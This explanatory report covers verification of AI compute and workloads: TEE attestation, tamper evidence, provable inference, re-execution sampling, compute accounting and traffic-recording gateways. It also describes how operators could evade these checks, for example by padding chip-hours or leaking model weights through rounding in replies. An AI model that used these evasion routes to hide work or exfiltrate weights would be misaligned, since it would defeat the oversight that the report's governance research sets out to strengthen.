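An operator may not need to steal anything, because an administrator can keep rights inside a machine that has passed attestation, as Schambach and colleagues found with Kubernetes. The measurements are still accurate, since attestation confirms that the machine is running the approved software, and that software includes a way in for administrators.

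The hospital can deal with this by renting a machine whose image has no remote login and keeping control of the software that manages the machine. An inspecting party can't administer a rival's data centre, so it would have to insist on an image that shuts out the operator's engineers. The operator would probably object, because its engineers would find it much harder to work out why a training run had crashed.

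### Chips altered before delivery

A chip altered during design or manufacture can still hold a genuine key and pass every check. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed ways to detect or prevent such alterations. They concluded that no single technique gives enough protection and recommended several layers of defence. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper on recording a data centre's traffic, cite this conclusion with regard to highly capable adversaries and add that nobody can patch such alterations once the chips are in use.

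A country that imports GPUs may fear that the exporter has hidden a means of spying or sabotage in them, while the exporter may fear that the importer has since tampered with them. If the country under inspection designs and makes its own chips, it controls every stage, and the inspecting party has no trusted manufacturer to rely on.

Accidental design flaws can help a cheating operator as much as deliberate ones. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. The count partly reflects how hard people looked, but it doesn't suggest a mature technology. The security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed often favoured putting security functions in a separate, simpler part of the chip, which leading AI chips lack. One said it was "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give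 up performance for security.

Products can become more secure, though. Breaking secure boot on iPhones was common in the early and mid-2010s. Baker and colleagues quote a 2024 assessment that publicly known methods worked only on phones that had gone several years without an update.

Updates can't fix a flaw in the circuits, or in firmware that the factory writes permanently into the chip, so replacing the chip may be the only fix. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing a fleet of 100,000 would cost $3 billion.

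### Seals, enclosures and guards

Ansari proposes tamper evidence as the standard, which is easier to achieve than a chip that nobody can break. A state could still attack its own hardware, but it would leave traces for inspectors to find. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly relies on detecting the diversion of nuclear material.

Signs of tampering are useful only if somebody can see them. Entrust's *Physical Security*, a manual for devices that store cryptographic keys, describes a device whose sensitive parts are set in epoxy, which would show marks if somebody cut into it. But the epoxy is inside a sealed case where nobody can inspect it, so Entrust counts the epoxy as tamper-resistant and relies on the case's seal for tamper evidence.

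Inspectors don't have to open every server. If the operator has tampered with a fraction f of its servers and inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In a fleet of 12,500 eight-GPU servers, tampering with 5% of the servers would affect 5,000 GPUs, and inspecting 60 servers at random would give a 95% chance of catching it. If the operator had tampered with only 1%, inspectors would need to examine about 300 servers for the same chance. But if a careless verifier let the operator use one stolen key for the whole fleet, the operator would need to tamper with only one server, and 60 inspections would have a 0.5% chance of finding it. Random inspection and the register of devices therefore depend on each other.

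Repairs make this harder, because technicians have a good reason to break a seal each time they replace a GPU. An inspecting party must witness those repairs or examine the servers before they are resealed, because otherwise a broken seal proves nothing. MITRE's *Physical Enclosure Hardening* lists the routine work that goes with protected enclosures, including equipment inventories, access control and maintenance records. The failure rate assumed earlier implies about 5,000 replacements a year, so this work probably costs more than the seals.

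Better enclosures contain sensors that detect signs of intrusion such as light, pressure or a change in voltage. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* explains that designers put whole systems in such enclosures because building defences into every chip is slow and expensive. Work on enclosures for AI servers is at an early stage. Jonathan H, recruiting for TamperSec, writes that the company's enclosure prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, but this is the company's own claim. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expects to publish its first design profile in late 2026 and proof-of-concept systems later.

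Guards and cameras are available now. The cloud company's own guards help the hospital by making it harder for a rogue employee to reach a server, but an inspecting party needs its own people or cameras on site. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, and a company with several sites would need many posts. The operator will also worry about spying by inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control the host's representatives accompany inspectors continuously, which reduces that risk but requires more staff.

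### Open designs, firmware recovery and independent evidence

Guards can't detect a backdoor that was already in the chip when it arrived. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose that chip makers disclose the designs of the security-critical parts, so that both sides can look for flaws. Inspectors would then take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope to see whether it matches the design.

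Checking a modern chip against its design can mean examining up to 100 layers, and it destroys the chip. Losing 60 chips at $30,000 each would cost $1.8 million before any laboratory work, a small sum compared with the price of the fleet. The bigger drawback is probably that chip makers would have to disclose trade secrets. A match also proves only that the factory followed the design. Somebody still has to check that the design has no backdoor, and that the open security component really controls the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy.

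Some hypervisors are easier to vet than Linux. Linux has millions of lines of code, while these hypervisors have only tens of thousands, few enough that engineers might prove mathematically that they behave as specified. Introducing new hardware takes longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop governance features for chips, and another four years before enough data centres have them.

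Firmware recovery is cheaper, and restores a known good version after an attack or a bad update, though it requires some downtime and a fresh attestation. This helps an honest operator whose servers somebody else has attacked. It does little against an owner who wants the bad firmware, because the owner can reinstall it after the inspector leaves. Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that can only increase, and does so whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. Inspectors could then see that the chip had run without approved firmware, even if the approved version was back in place.

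The last remedy is to collect evidence that doesn't depend on the AI chips, such as data from network taps and power sensors or reports from whistleblowers. If two sources each miss 20% of violations and fail for unrelated reasons, together they miss only 4%. The traffic recorder that Cankaya and colleagues propose doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, since each side can watch what the other's equipment sends. They estimate that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But nobody has tested the complete design, and it works only at a physically monitored site, so guards would still be needed.

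### What hardware evidence alone can carry

Suppose that an outsider thinks there is a probability p that the operator is cheating, that an honest operator always passes attestation, and that a cheating one can fake a pass with probability q. After a pass, the probability of cheating is

pq / (pq + 1 − p)

If p is 10%, a pass reduces the suspicion to about 0.6% when q is 5%, but only to about 9% when q is 90%. The same signed report can therefore justify much more confidence in one operator than in another.

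For the hospital, q is low against the people it mainly fears. If it controls its own software and has checked the evidence properly, it can rely on a pass to keep out other tenants, intruders on the host and remote administrators. A pass doesn't exclude somebody who handles the server. A large cloud company has guards and a reputation to lose, which is probably enough for most patient records. If the server belongs to a stranger on a GPU marketplace, it may be in their home, and the hospital shouldn't send the key.

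A domestic regulator can use the evidence for routine supervision. Ansari rates TEE attestation a strong fit for domestic rules but usable only with caveats for treaties. The difference is reasonable because a regulator can have legal powers to enter the building, question engineers and impose penalties. A company would need skilled staff to help fake the evidence, and any of them might report it. On its own, a passed check can support a claim that a registered server started with approved software, but settling a serious accusation against the server's owner would require an inspection.

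A rival state should assume that q is high. A pass then adds little to what the operator has already declared. Failures are more informative because an unapproved firmware version or a duplicate identity gives inspectors a particular server to examine. Baker and colleagues say existing chips may turn out to be secure enough, but they expect that without a major effort, possibly including replacing millions of chips, on-chip checks will have flaws that nobody can repair. A state with only this evidence would have no good reason to believe that its rival was complying.

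## How can a verifier check which model ran and what it did?

Even when a server honestly passes attestation, a verifier may not know which model it ran or what the model did, because the approved software reads the weights from a file after launch. There are three ways to check the workload itself. A program inside a TEE can hash the model and sign a statement about how it used the model. The operator can supply a mathematical proof that a reply came from a particular model. Or somebody else can run part of the work again and compare the results. The extra computing ranges from a few per cent to more than 90 times the original work, and the method that needs the least depends on the same hardware that a rival state has good reason to doubt.

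### Running the check inside a TEE

Suppose a regulator wants a model's score on a safety test. The developer won't hand over the weights, and the auditor won't hand over the questions, since a developer who has seen them can train the model to pass. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose that both send their secrets to a TEE instead:

1. The TEE boots from a public image, and the developer and the auditor each check its evidence.
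2. The developer encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test program and questions, so that only this TEE can read them.
3. The TEE hashes all three and runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model or the test program from interfering with the earlier measurements.
4. It signs a statement that ties the three hashes to the score and publishes it in a public log.
5. When a user later sends a prompt, a TEE loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the logged one. Otherwise it returns the reply with signed evidence that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the test score.

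The last step deals with the regulator's main worry, that a company could test one model and serve another.

The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in an AWS Nitro enclave and produced only 1.84 tokens a second. An ordinary GPU running the uncompressed model produced 202. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of CPU cores without an enclave, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but that is for the CPU without the enclave.

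Most of this comes from using a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on confidential GPUs to have an overhead of about five times. That looks pessimistic, since the worst throughput loss in the later GPU studies was about 40%.

Compression is a more lasting problem. The design lets a TEE certify that a small model is a compressed copy of a larger one, so that auditors can audit the copy instead of the original. But the compressed model got 51.4% of a general-knowledge test right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, which ran on the GPU and also had a longer context. If compression can change that score, it can also change a safety score, so a regulator would do better to insist on testing the version the company serves.

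A test score doesn't show how the developer made the model. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to training, fine-tuning, compression and chat sessions. It calls this property attestation, meaning evidence of a relation between an operation, its inputs and its outputs, such as "this model came from fine-tuning that one on this dataset". A protected virtual machine on an Intel CPU hashes the inputs, runs the operation with an H100 GPU in confidential mode, and hashes the outputs. It then puts the hashes and the GPU's attestation token in the free field of the CPU's quote, so one signature covers everything.

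A verifier can check which model ran and what it did without being present or having the data. A regulator that has already approved a dataset can recognise it by its hash. If the output hash of each operation matches the input hash of the next, the regulator can trace a model from its training data to a chat reply.

Large datasets make the hashing awkward. They sit on a disk that the operator controls, so the operator could change a record after the TEE has hashed the whole file. The TEE therefore has to hash each record as it reads it. But training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash, like the one in the boot registers, depends on the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which doesn't. A simple version adds up the hashes of the records, where M is a very large number:

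H = h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ) mod M

Shuffling the records leaves H unchanged, while altering one changes it.

The overhead was under 11% for common operations. Chantasantitam and colleagues define efficiency relative to confidential computing on the same machine, so this is probably in addition to the overhead of confidential mode. A hash identifies a dataset without revealing its contents, so a person or another attested program has to examine them. The design also assumes that nobody taps the memory bus or swaps the GPU, which a rival state can't take for granted.

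### Proving the computation

A provider can use a cryptographic proof to show which model produced a reply. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. With a reply, it later sends a proof that the committed weights produce that reply from that prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. The proof does not depend on which chip ran the model, so the method would also work for accelerators that produce no signed evidence.

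It may seem odd that checking a computation can be so much easier than doing it. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, gives the flavour. Suppose the provider claims that C is the product of two n-by-n matrices A and B. Recomputing C takes about n³ multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random vector r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

which takes about 3n². For n = 4,096, that is roughly 1,400 times less work. If the arithmetic is on whole numbers modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime. The provider must fix C before it learns r, or it could construct a wrong C that passes. Real proof systems apply related tests to every step of the model. They also hide the matrices, and take their random numbers from a hash of what the provider has already committed to, so the two sides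 never have to exchange messages.

In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, the largest demonstration so far. Its researchers proved replies from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main figures:

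| | FlashProve |
|---|---|
| Speed of proving on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check it on a CPU | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| GPU time compared with ordinary software | 72 times on average, 94 times under the heaviest load |

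At that speed, a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds of GPU time. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

The ratio in the last row of the table compares proving with prompt processing only, as Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. The ratio would be lower if it counted all the GPU time needed to answer a user, because a GPU reads a prompt much faster than it writes a reply of the same length. It would still be far too high for an operator to prove every request. But if the operator proved only one request in 1,000, chosen by the verifier after the reply has gone out, proving would add 7–9% to the GPU time for processing the prompts.

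*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, points out that each FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, the one that the model ranks highest after the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which chat services normally use to choose among likely tokens, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as if it were complete. Infobae adds that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and doesn't hide the model's architecture. The time it takes to generate a proof might also leak information about the weights.

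The verifier also has to trust the checking software. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow verifier in it. The fast verifier meant for everyday use has no such guarantee, although Help Net Security reports that the two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof. FlashProve's code repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact, according to Ticong, and Anthropic has announced no plan to use it in its commercial services.

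Sable covers a whole reply, including the random sampling and the point where the model stops. On one workstation GPU, it proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Solberg's own serving software. A proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB, and one CPU core checks it in 19 seconds. Because of Sable's simpler design, each proof reveals a little about the weights. About 20,000 proofs would give away a closed model, so Solberg recommends Sable for open models and for auditors.

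### Why honest replies don't match the proof

Both systems prove a slightly different computation from the one a commercial service runs. GPUs normally compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can therefore change the result. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If the GPU adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

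A GPU splits long sums among many small processors. How it splits them depends on the software and on how many other users' requests it is handling. The same prompt, sent twice to the same model, can therefore produce slightly different scores for the possible next tokens. The model usually picks the same token anyway, but if two tokens are nearly tied, it can pick a different one. Every later token may then differ too, because the model builds on what it has already written.

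A proof is about exact equations, so it can't tolerate this. FlashProve and Sable replace the floating-point model with one that uses whole numbers, where the order of a sum makes no difference. The whole-number model is close to the original but not the same. Solberg reports that FlashProve's preferred token differed from the ordinary 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, and if the differences were independent, the chance that a 100-token reply matches everywhere would be

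0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

This fits Ticong's report that none of 192 stored floating-point replies matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. An honest provider serving the ordinary floating-point model would fail the exact check on nearly every long reply.

The provider could serve the whole-number model instead. Sable's version agrees with the 16-bit original at only 86.3% of positions, but whole-number versions of two other models scored within two points of their originals on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test. Many customers wouldn't notice a difference of that size. But the provider would have to give up software that engineers have spent years making fast.

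A verifier could instead accept replies that are close to the whole-number model's but not identical. This lets honest providers pass, but a provider running a similar, cheaper model may pass too.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to let the provider keep its ordinary software. Despite the name, it is a separate project by an independent researcher. The service runs as usual and records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. Afterwards, the provider proves that a random sample of blocks was correct to within a set rounding error. Each block starts from its own recorded inputs, so small errors don't build up across blocks. In calibration tests on five models, the error limits rejected none of about 1.85 million honest blocks. Complete proofs are still small in scale. The main test used a 0.6-billion-parameter model and took 450 seconds of GPU time.

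Its guarantee is also much weaker than that of an exact proof. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and always pass. Song argues that cheating that saves real money, such as sending a request to a smaller model, makes nearly every block wrong.

### Running a sample again

A verifier can check work by re-execution, which needs no special mathematics. The operator keeps a record of each piece of work, including its inputs, outputs, weights and code, and gives the verifier a hash of all the records. The verifier then picks some records at random, reruns that work on hardware it trusts, and compares the results. The operator must provide the hash before the verifier chooses, because an operator who knew the selection in advance could make only those records accurate.

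The formula for inspecting servers at random also applies to records. If a fraction p of the records is false, each check misses the fraud with probability 1 − p, so k independent checks catch it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%. A 95% chance of detection takes roughly 3/p checks, or about 300 if 1% of the records are false.

The formula doesn't include the size of the fleet, so sampling uses only a tiny share of a large operator's computing. Suppose each record covers one minute of work on one server. Repeating 3,200 of them takes about 53 server-hours, while a fleet of 12,500 servers delivers 300,000 server-hours every day. For violations on the scale that Baker and colleagues had in mind, 300 checks would probably be enough in a fleet of that size. The records need to cover equal amounts of computing, or the verifier has to weight its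 sampling by computing time. Otherwise an operator could hide one very large job among many small ones.

The number of checks needed depends partly on who chooses the sample. In Song's scheme the provider can derive the sample from a hash of its own data, so it can keep changing the data in private until the sample misses the bad blocks. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half of the blocks are bad, 105 checks all miss them with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the provider's chance of success after 2⁶⁴ attempts is about 2⁻⁴¹. If the inspecting party chooses the sample itself and half of the records are bad, five checks catch the operator 97% of the time.

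The formula assumes that a check always detects a false record and never rejects an honest one, but rounding differences make both assumptions false. If a check detects only half of the false records, the 96% falls to 80%. If it wrongly rejects one honest record in 1,000, 3,200 checks produce about three false alarms. That is as many as the genuine cases they would find at 0.1% misreporting, so an inspecting party couldn't accuse anybody on the basis of a failed check alone.

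One remedy is to make the runs repeatable. Software can fix the order of additions in every sum, though this slows the runs somewhat, and a recorded seed allows the random sampling to be reproduced. Two runs on the same kind of chip should then agree exactly, and any difference is suspicious. But the operator has to use this software for all its work before anyone knows which part will be checked.

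Otherwise the checker has to allow some tolerance. It can feed the recorded reply into the declared model and test whether each token was a plausible choice at its position, so that one early difference doesn't make the rest of the comparison useless. This is also faster than generating the reply again, because the model can process all the tokens at once. TOPLOC, a similar method that Solberg describes, compares hashed features of the model's internal values and accepts small numerical differences.

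Any tolerance lets a dishonest operator skip some computation undetected, and measurements suggest that the amount can be large. Song tested how much a provider could save by ignoring earlier parts of a text that hardly affect the result. A provider that knew exactly which parts to ignore could stay within ordinary rounding error while skipping 12% to 15% of the computation at a context of 4,000 tokens, and 34% to 55% at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Checking one more intermediate value cut these savings to 6–8% and 19–37%. These are upper limits for one small model, but an operator who achieved even part of these savings across a large fleet would free thousands of GPUs for other work.

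Re-execution also exposes the most secrets, since whoever repeats the work needs the weights, the prompts and the code. Song notes that an ordinary customer of a closed model never has these. A domestic regulator might demand them under confidentiality rules. Rival states would need a place to run the checks where neither could steal the other's secrets, such as a cluster that both trust.

### Checking an ordinary GPU from inside a TEE

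The checker can also be a TEE in the operator's own server, which keeps the secrets on site. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Such training caps each example's influence on the model and adds random noise at every step. The noise makes the model worse, so a company might be tempted to leave it out and claim to have added it.

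In one design, an ordinary GPU that nobody has to trust does the heavy calculation. A CPU in a TEE keeps the official copy of the model, adds the noise needed for private training, and checks a random selection of the GPU's steps by repeating them. This works with older GPUs that have no TEE, such as the A100. On language-model tasks, training this way took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training, while doing everything inside the CPU's TEE took eight to nine times as long.

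If the TEE checks 2% of the steps, it has a 98% chance of catching a company that cheats on 200 steps, but only a 64% chance of catching one that cheats on 50. Ge and colleagues therefore tested what a company could gain from cheating rarely. In the attacks they tried, cheating on fewer than 50 steps, less than 1% of the steps in the language-model runs, brought little or no benefit. They do not claim that this holds for every attack.

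They also treat numerical tolerance as a weakness, because a GPU could bias every step by an amount too small to fail any single check. The TEE therefore rejects large differences and keeps a running total of the smaller ones in the steps it checks. Other re-execution schemes could do the same, since ordinary rounding errors should mostly cancel out while a deliberate bias would add up.

### What would work for frontier training

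| | Check inside a TEE | Cryptographic proof | Re-execution of a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | Under 11% for common operations, plus confidential mode | 72–94 times the prompt processing for each request proved | One repeat of each sampled piece |
| Hardware needed | CPUs and GPUs with TEEs | A GPU for the prover, an ordinary CPU for the verifier | A facility that can run the model, or a TEE on site |
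| What the verifier has to trust | The chip maker, and that the operator hasn't broken the chip | The mathematics and the checking software | The machine that repeats the work |
| Secrets exposed | Hashes and results | Architecture, but not weights, with FlashProve | Weights, data and code, to whoever repeats the work |
| Frontier-scale training | Possible in principle, untested across thousands of servers | Out of reach | Possible for a small sample of steps |

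Proofs of training are much further from practical use than proofs of replies. Ge and colleagues cite overheads of more than 1,000 times for privately training models with only 10 million parameters. A frontier model may have 100,000 times as many.

Sampling looks more realistic. As a rough example, suppose a run trains a trillion-parameter model on 10,000 GPUs, at ten seconds a step. Repeating one step takes 100,000 GPU-seconds, or about 17 minutes on a cluster of 100 GPUs. If the operator misreported 1% of the steps, the 300 checks needed to expose it would take that cluster three and a half days, and 3,200 checks would take 37 days. Each check would start from the operator's own saved state, so rounding errors wouldn't build up over the run.

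Storage is the harder part. Each saved state of a trillion-parameter model takes up 12 terabytes, at 12 bytes per parameter for the weight and the two running averages that training software usually keeps with it. The operator would have to keep the states from before and after each step until the inspecting party said whether it wanted them. It would also have to allow the saved states and the training data onto the cluster, and these are among the things a frontier developer guards most closely.

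Checking which model answers users is much closer to practical use. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. The hospital can already do it with a TEE that hashes the weights as it loads them, which adds almost no overhead beyond that of confidential mode. A regulator could ask for the same evidence on every request, and for proofs of a few replies it chooses, once the provider is willing to serve a model that uses whole-number arithmetic.

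A state inspecting a rival's AI workloads has to rely mostly on re-execution, because the other methods either depend on hardware the rival controls or can't yet handle training. Even perfect re-execution covers only the work that the operator has recorded, and a forbidden training run would not be in the records. The inspecting state therefore also needs compute accounting to show that the declared work adds up to everything the chips could have done.

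## How would a verifier know that no work at a site was left out?

Suppose an operator declares 95 jobs, and an inspecting party re-executes a sample of them and finds every sampled record true. This is good evidence that the 95 records are accurate, but it doesn't show whether the operator ran other jobs. To find missing work, the inspecting party has to work out from the hardware how much computing the site could have delivered.

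Omitted work gets harder to detect with each additional provider. Developers rent from several clouds, and clouds also rent chips from one another. If cloud A leases 5,000 chips to cloud B, A can truthfully report that it ran no jobs on them, and B can truthfully report every job in its own buildings, but neither report covers what the leased chips did. If both clouds list the same job instead, the records show more work than the chips did, and the excess can hide work missing elsewhere. The verifier therefore has to match the providers' records against one another, and each provider adds an inventory and a set of job records that could be wrong.

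### Chips times hours

Compute accounting is a subtraction:

unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours) − chip-hours of checked work

A site with 50,000 chips has 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month of 720 hours. If the checked work accounts for 95% of them, 1.8 million are left over, the equivalent of 2,500 chips running all month. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is about 40% of an H100's peak speed and realistic for training, this comes to

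1.8 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. One site's remainder is about a quarter of that, so four such sites would be enough to pass the threshold, as would a single site that left the same remainder four months in a row. Ten such sites would leave 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

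The ten-site total matters only if the operator can combine the work. The sites could train one model together over long-distance links, although exchanging updates that way is slow. They could also take turns, each passing a saved model to the next, or generate training data for a run elsewhere. If the operator can do none of this, it has ten separate runs, each well below the threshold. A verifier that can't rule out such combining would need to cut the remainder at each site to about 1.9% to keep the total under 10²⁵.

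Sites run by honest operators have remainders too, because chips break and jobs crash. From Meta's figures for training Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the example site would have about 720 failures a month. If each one stopped a run on 16,384 GPUs for ten minutes, the site would lose nearly 2 million chip-hours, which is more than the 5%. An honest operator could therefore easily leave as much time unexplained as a cheating one.

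How much of a site's chip-hours can go unexplained is partly a political decision. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* gives a precedent from 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were based on how much doubt and spying each government would accept, not on a technical calculation, since inspectors would also see other things at the sites. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Negotiators on AI would face a similar trade-off, because explaining the last few per cent of a site's chip-hours means showing the other side more of what the site does.

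### Padding, duplicates and jobs that aren't AI

The subtraction is accurate only if the operator reports the chip-hours for each job accurately. Re-execution can show that a result is correct, but this doesn't confirm the chip-hours, because a slow program and a fast one can give the same result. An operator could claim that a job took 1,000 chips 100 hours when better software had finished it in 90. The records would balance, and the operator would have 10,000 chip-hours to spend on something else. If it overstated all the declared work at the example site by the same proportion, it would gain 3.4 million chip-hours, nearly twice the visible remainder.

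An inspector could re-run the operator's workload on the same kind of chip and accept no running time longer than its own. But the inspector would need software as fast as the operator's, and the operator's engineers probably know ways to speed it up that the inspector doesn't. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best speed a cluster could reach on a given workload, and the power it should draw, among the open research problems.

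They also identify duplicated operations as a difficulty for compute accounting. Some duplication is legitimate, as when a cluster repeats the last few steps after a crash. But an operator could also run a safety test once and declare it twice. Re-executing either record would give the declared result, so this check would not reveal that the second run never happened. The problem is less obvious with serving software, which often stores and reuses its calculations for text that many prompts share, such as a long set of standard instructions. An operator could process that text once and claim the chip-hours for processing it a million times.

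AI chips can also run weather models or simulations of molecules. If inspectors subtract those hours without checking the operator's claim, an operator can hide a training run by reporting it as a fluid dynamics simulation. Inspectors can re-execute such jobs if they get the program and the data, but a cloud company may have neither when a customer like the hospital uses confidential mode. For those hours, inspectors would need the customer's cooperation, perhaps through a signed statement from the TEE about which program and model it ran.

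Padding and duplicates both involve claiming work at a time when the chips were doing something else. A verifier can look for that with evidence collected from the site's cables or power supply while the chips are running.

### Hashing everything that leaves the site

A network tap copies or hashes the traffic on a data centre's cables. The traffic recorder that Cankaya and colleagues propose is a gateway that does this at the edge of the site, on every link to the outside world. Their reasoning is that a hidden training run is of little use to an operator who can't get the result out. The gateway would work as follows:

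1. Traffic from customers arrives encrypted, and the data centre decrypts it at the entrance, as many already do. The gateway sits just behind that point. If the site also encrypts its internal traffic, the operator has to keep the keys so that somebody can decrypt the records later.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, and it sends packets out on a fixed schedule.
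3. It hashes the contents and sends the inspecting party only the hashes, over a separate fibre. Both sides can record when each hash arrived.
4. The operator stores the full data.
5. Later, the inspecting party picks some of the hashes. The operator sends the matching prompts and replies to a mutually trusted cluster, a small facility that both sides accept as secure. The cluster reruns the work and checks that the output gives the same hash.

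The operator and the inspecting party monitor each other through passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre between two cables and contain no processor or software. The operator uses one to read everything sent to the inspecting party and confirm that only correct hashes get out. The operator also controls a device that evens out the timing of the hashes, in case the timing carries a message. The inspecting party uses a splitter after that device to check that the hashes come through unchanged.

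The second step needs so much care because ordinary network traffic has many places to hide a message. For example, a computer that opens a connection chooses a port number, and it could use 5000 to mean 0 and 5001 to mean 1. At 1,000 connections a second, that would move about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway replaces such choices with random numbers. If one side chose these numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two.

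Storage is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, and assume that every token leaves in its own packet with about 200 bytes of overhead.

| | Who stores it | Volume per year | Cost of disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full records | Operator | 1,260 petabytes | About €22.5 million |
| Hashes | Inspecting party | 200 petabytes | About €3.6 million |

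They give the first cost, based on €500 for a 28-terabyte disk, and the second follows from the same price. Both costs cover only the disks, not servers, electricity or spare copies. Even so, they put storage below 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and the volumes are deliberate overestimates. Hashing 100 packets together would shrink the hashes to 2 petabytes. It would also protect the operator's customers, because if each hash covered one token in predictable packaging, the inspecting party could hash all 200,000 or so tokens that a model uses and read every reply by matching the hashes.

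The gateway depends on the site mainly serving language-model replies to outside customers, and on the operator keeping everything the gateway hashes for as long as the agreement requires. Most importantly, it depends on there being no other route out of the building, including by radio or through the power lines.

The largest remaining leak is in the replies. Rounding makes even unaltered replies vary slightly, so re-execution has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token without exceeding the tolerance. The 50,000-chip site, producing 2,000 tokens a second on every chip, could leak 10 megabits a second. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model with two bytes per weight could be smuggled out in less than three weeks. This worst case assumes that every chip is answering requests and that the operator manipulates every reply. Software that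 makes runs exactly repeatable would close most of the leak. Cankaya and colleagues cite a version that DeepSeek published for one of its large models, apparently with little loss of speed.

A gateway also can't stop hidden work whose result is short. Faked hardware failures alone could carry about 1,000 bits a day out of a site with 200,000 GPUs, which is too slow for copying out a model but enough for several encryption keys. A training run that stays inside the building for three months may send almost nothing through the gateway. The hashes are much better evidence about serving than about training, because the operator can't later invent a million replies to fill a gap in its accounts.

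Taps on the cables between servers could reveal undeclared training, because the chips in a large run exchange data constantly. Baker and colleagues describe such taps, but it is still an open problem to tell from the traffic whether a cluster ran only the declared job. The strongest versions of these taps would also need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

All of this is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/8,000 of what their example site sends out. They argue that the design is feasible because the parts exist. Other teams have built devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of similar taps to timestamp trades. Nobody has yet put the parts together and let skilled attackers try to get data past them.

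### What the power supply gives away

A busy chip draws more power than an idle one, so an electricity meter offers a check on the total. If 50,000 busy chips draw 700 watts each, the site's chips use 35 megawatts. The 2,500 chips in the unexplained remainder account for 1.75 megawatts of that, which a meter can easily detect. But the inspecting party doesn't know how much power the declared work should have drawn. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, confidential mode with unpatched software cut a B200's power draw by 21%, about four times the remainder's 5% share.

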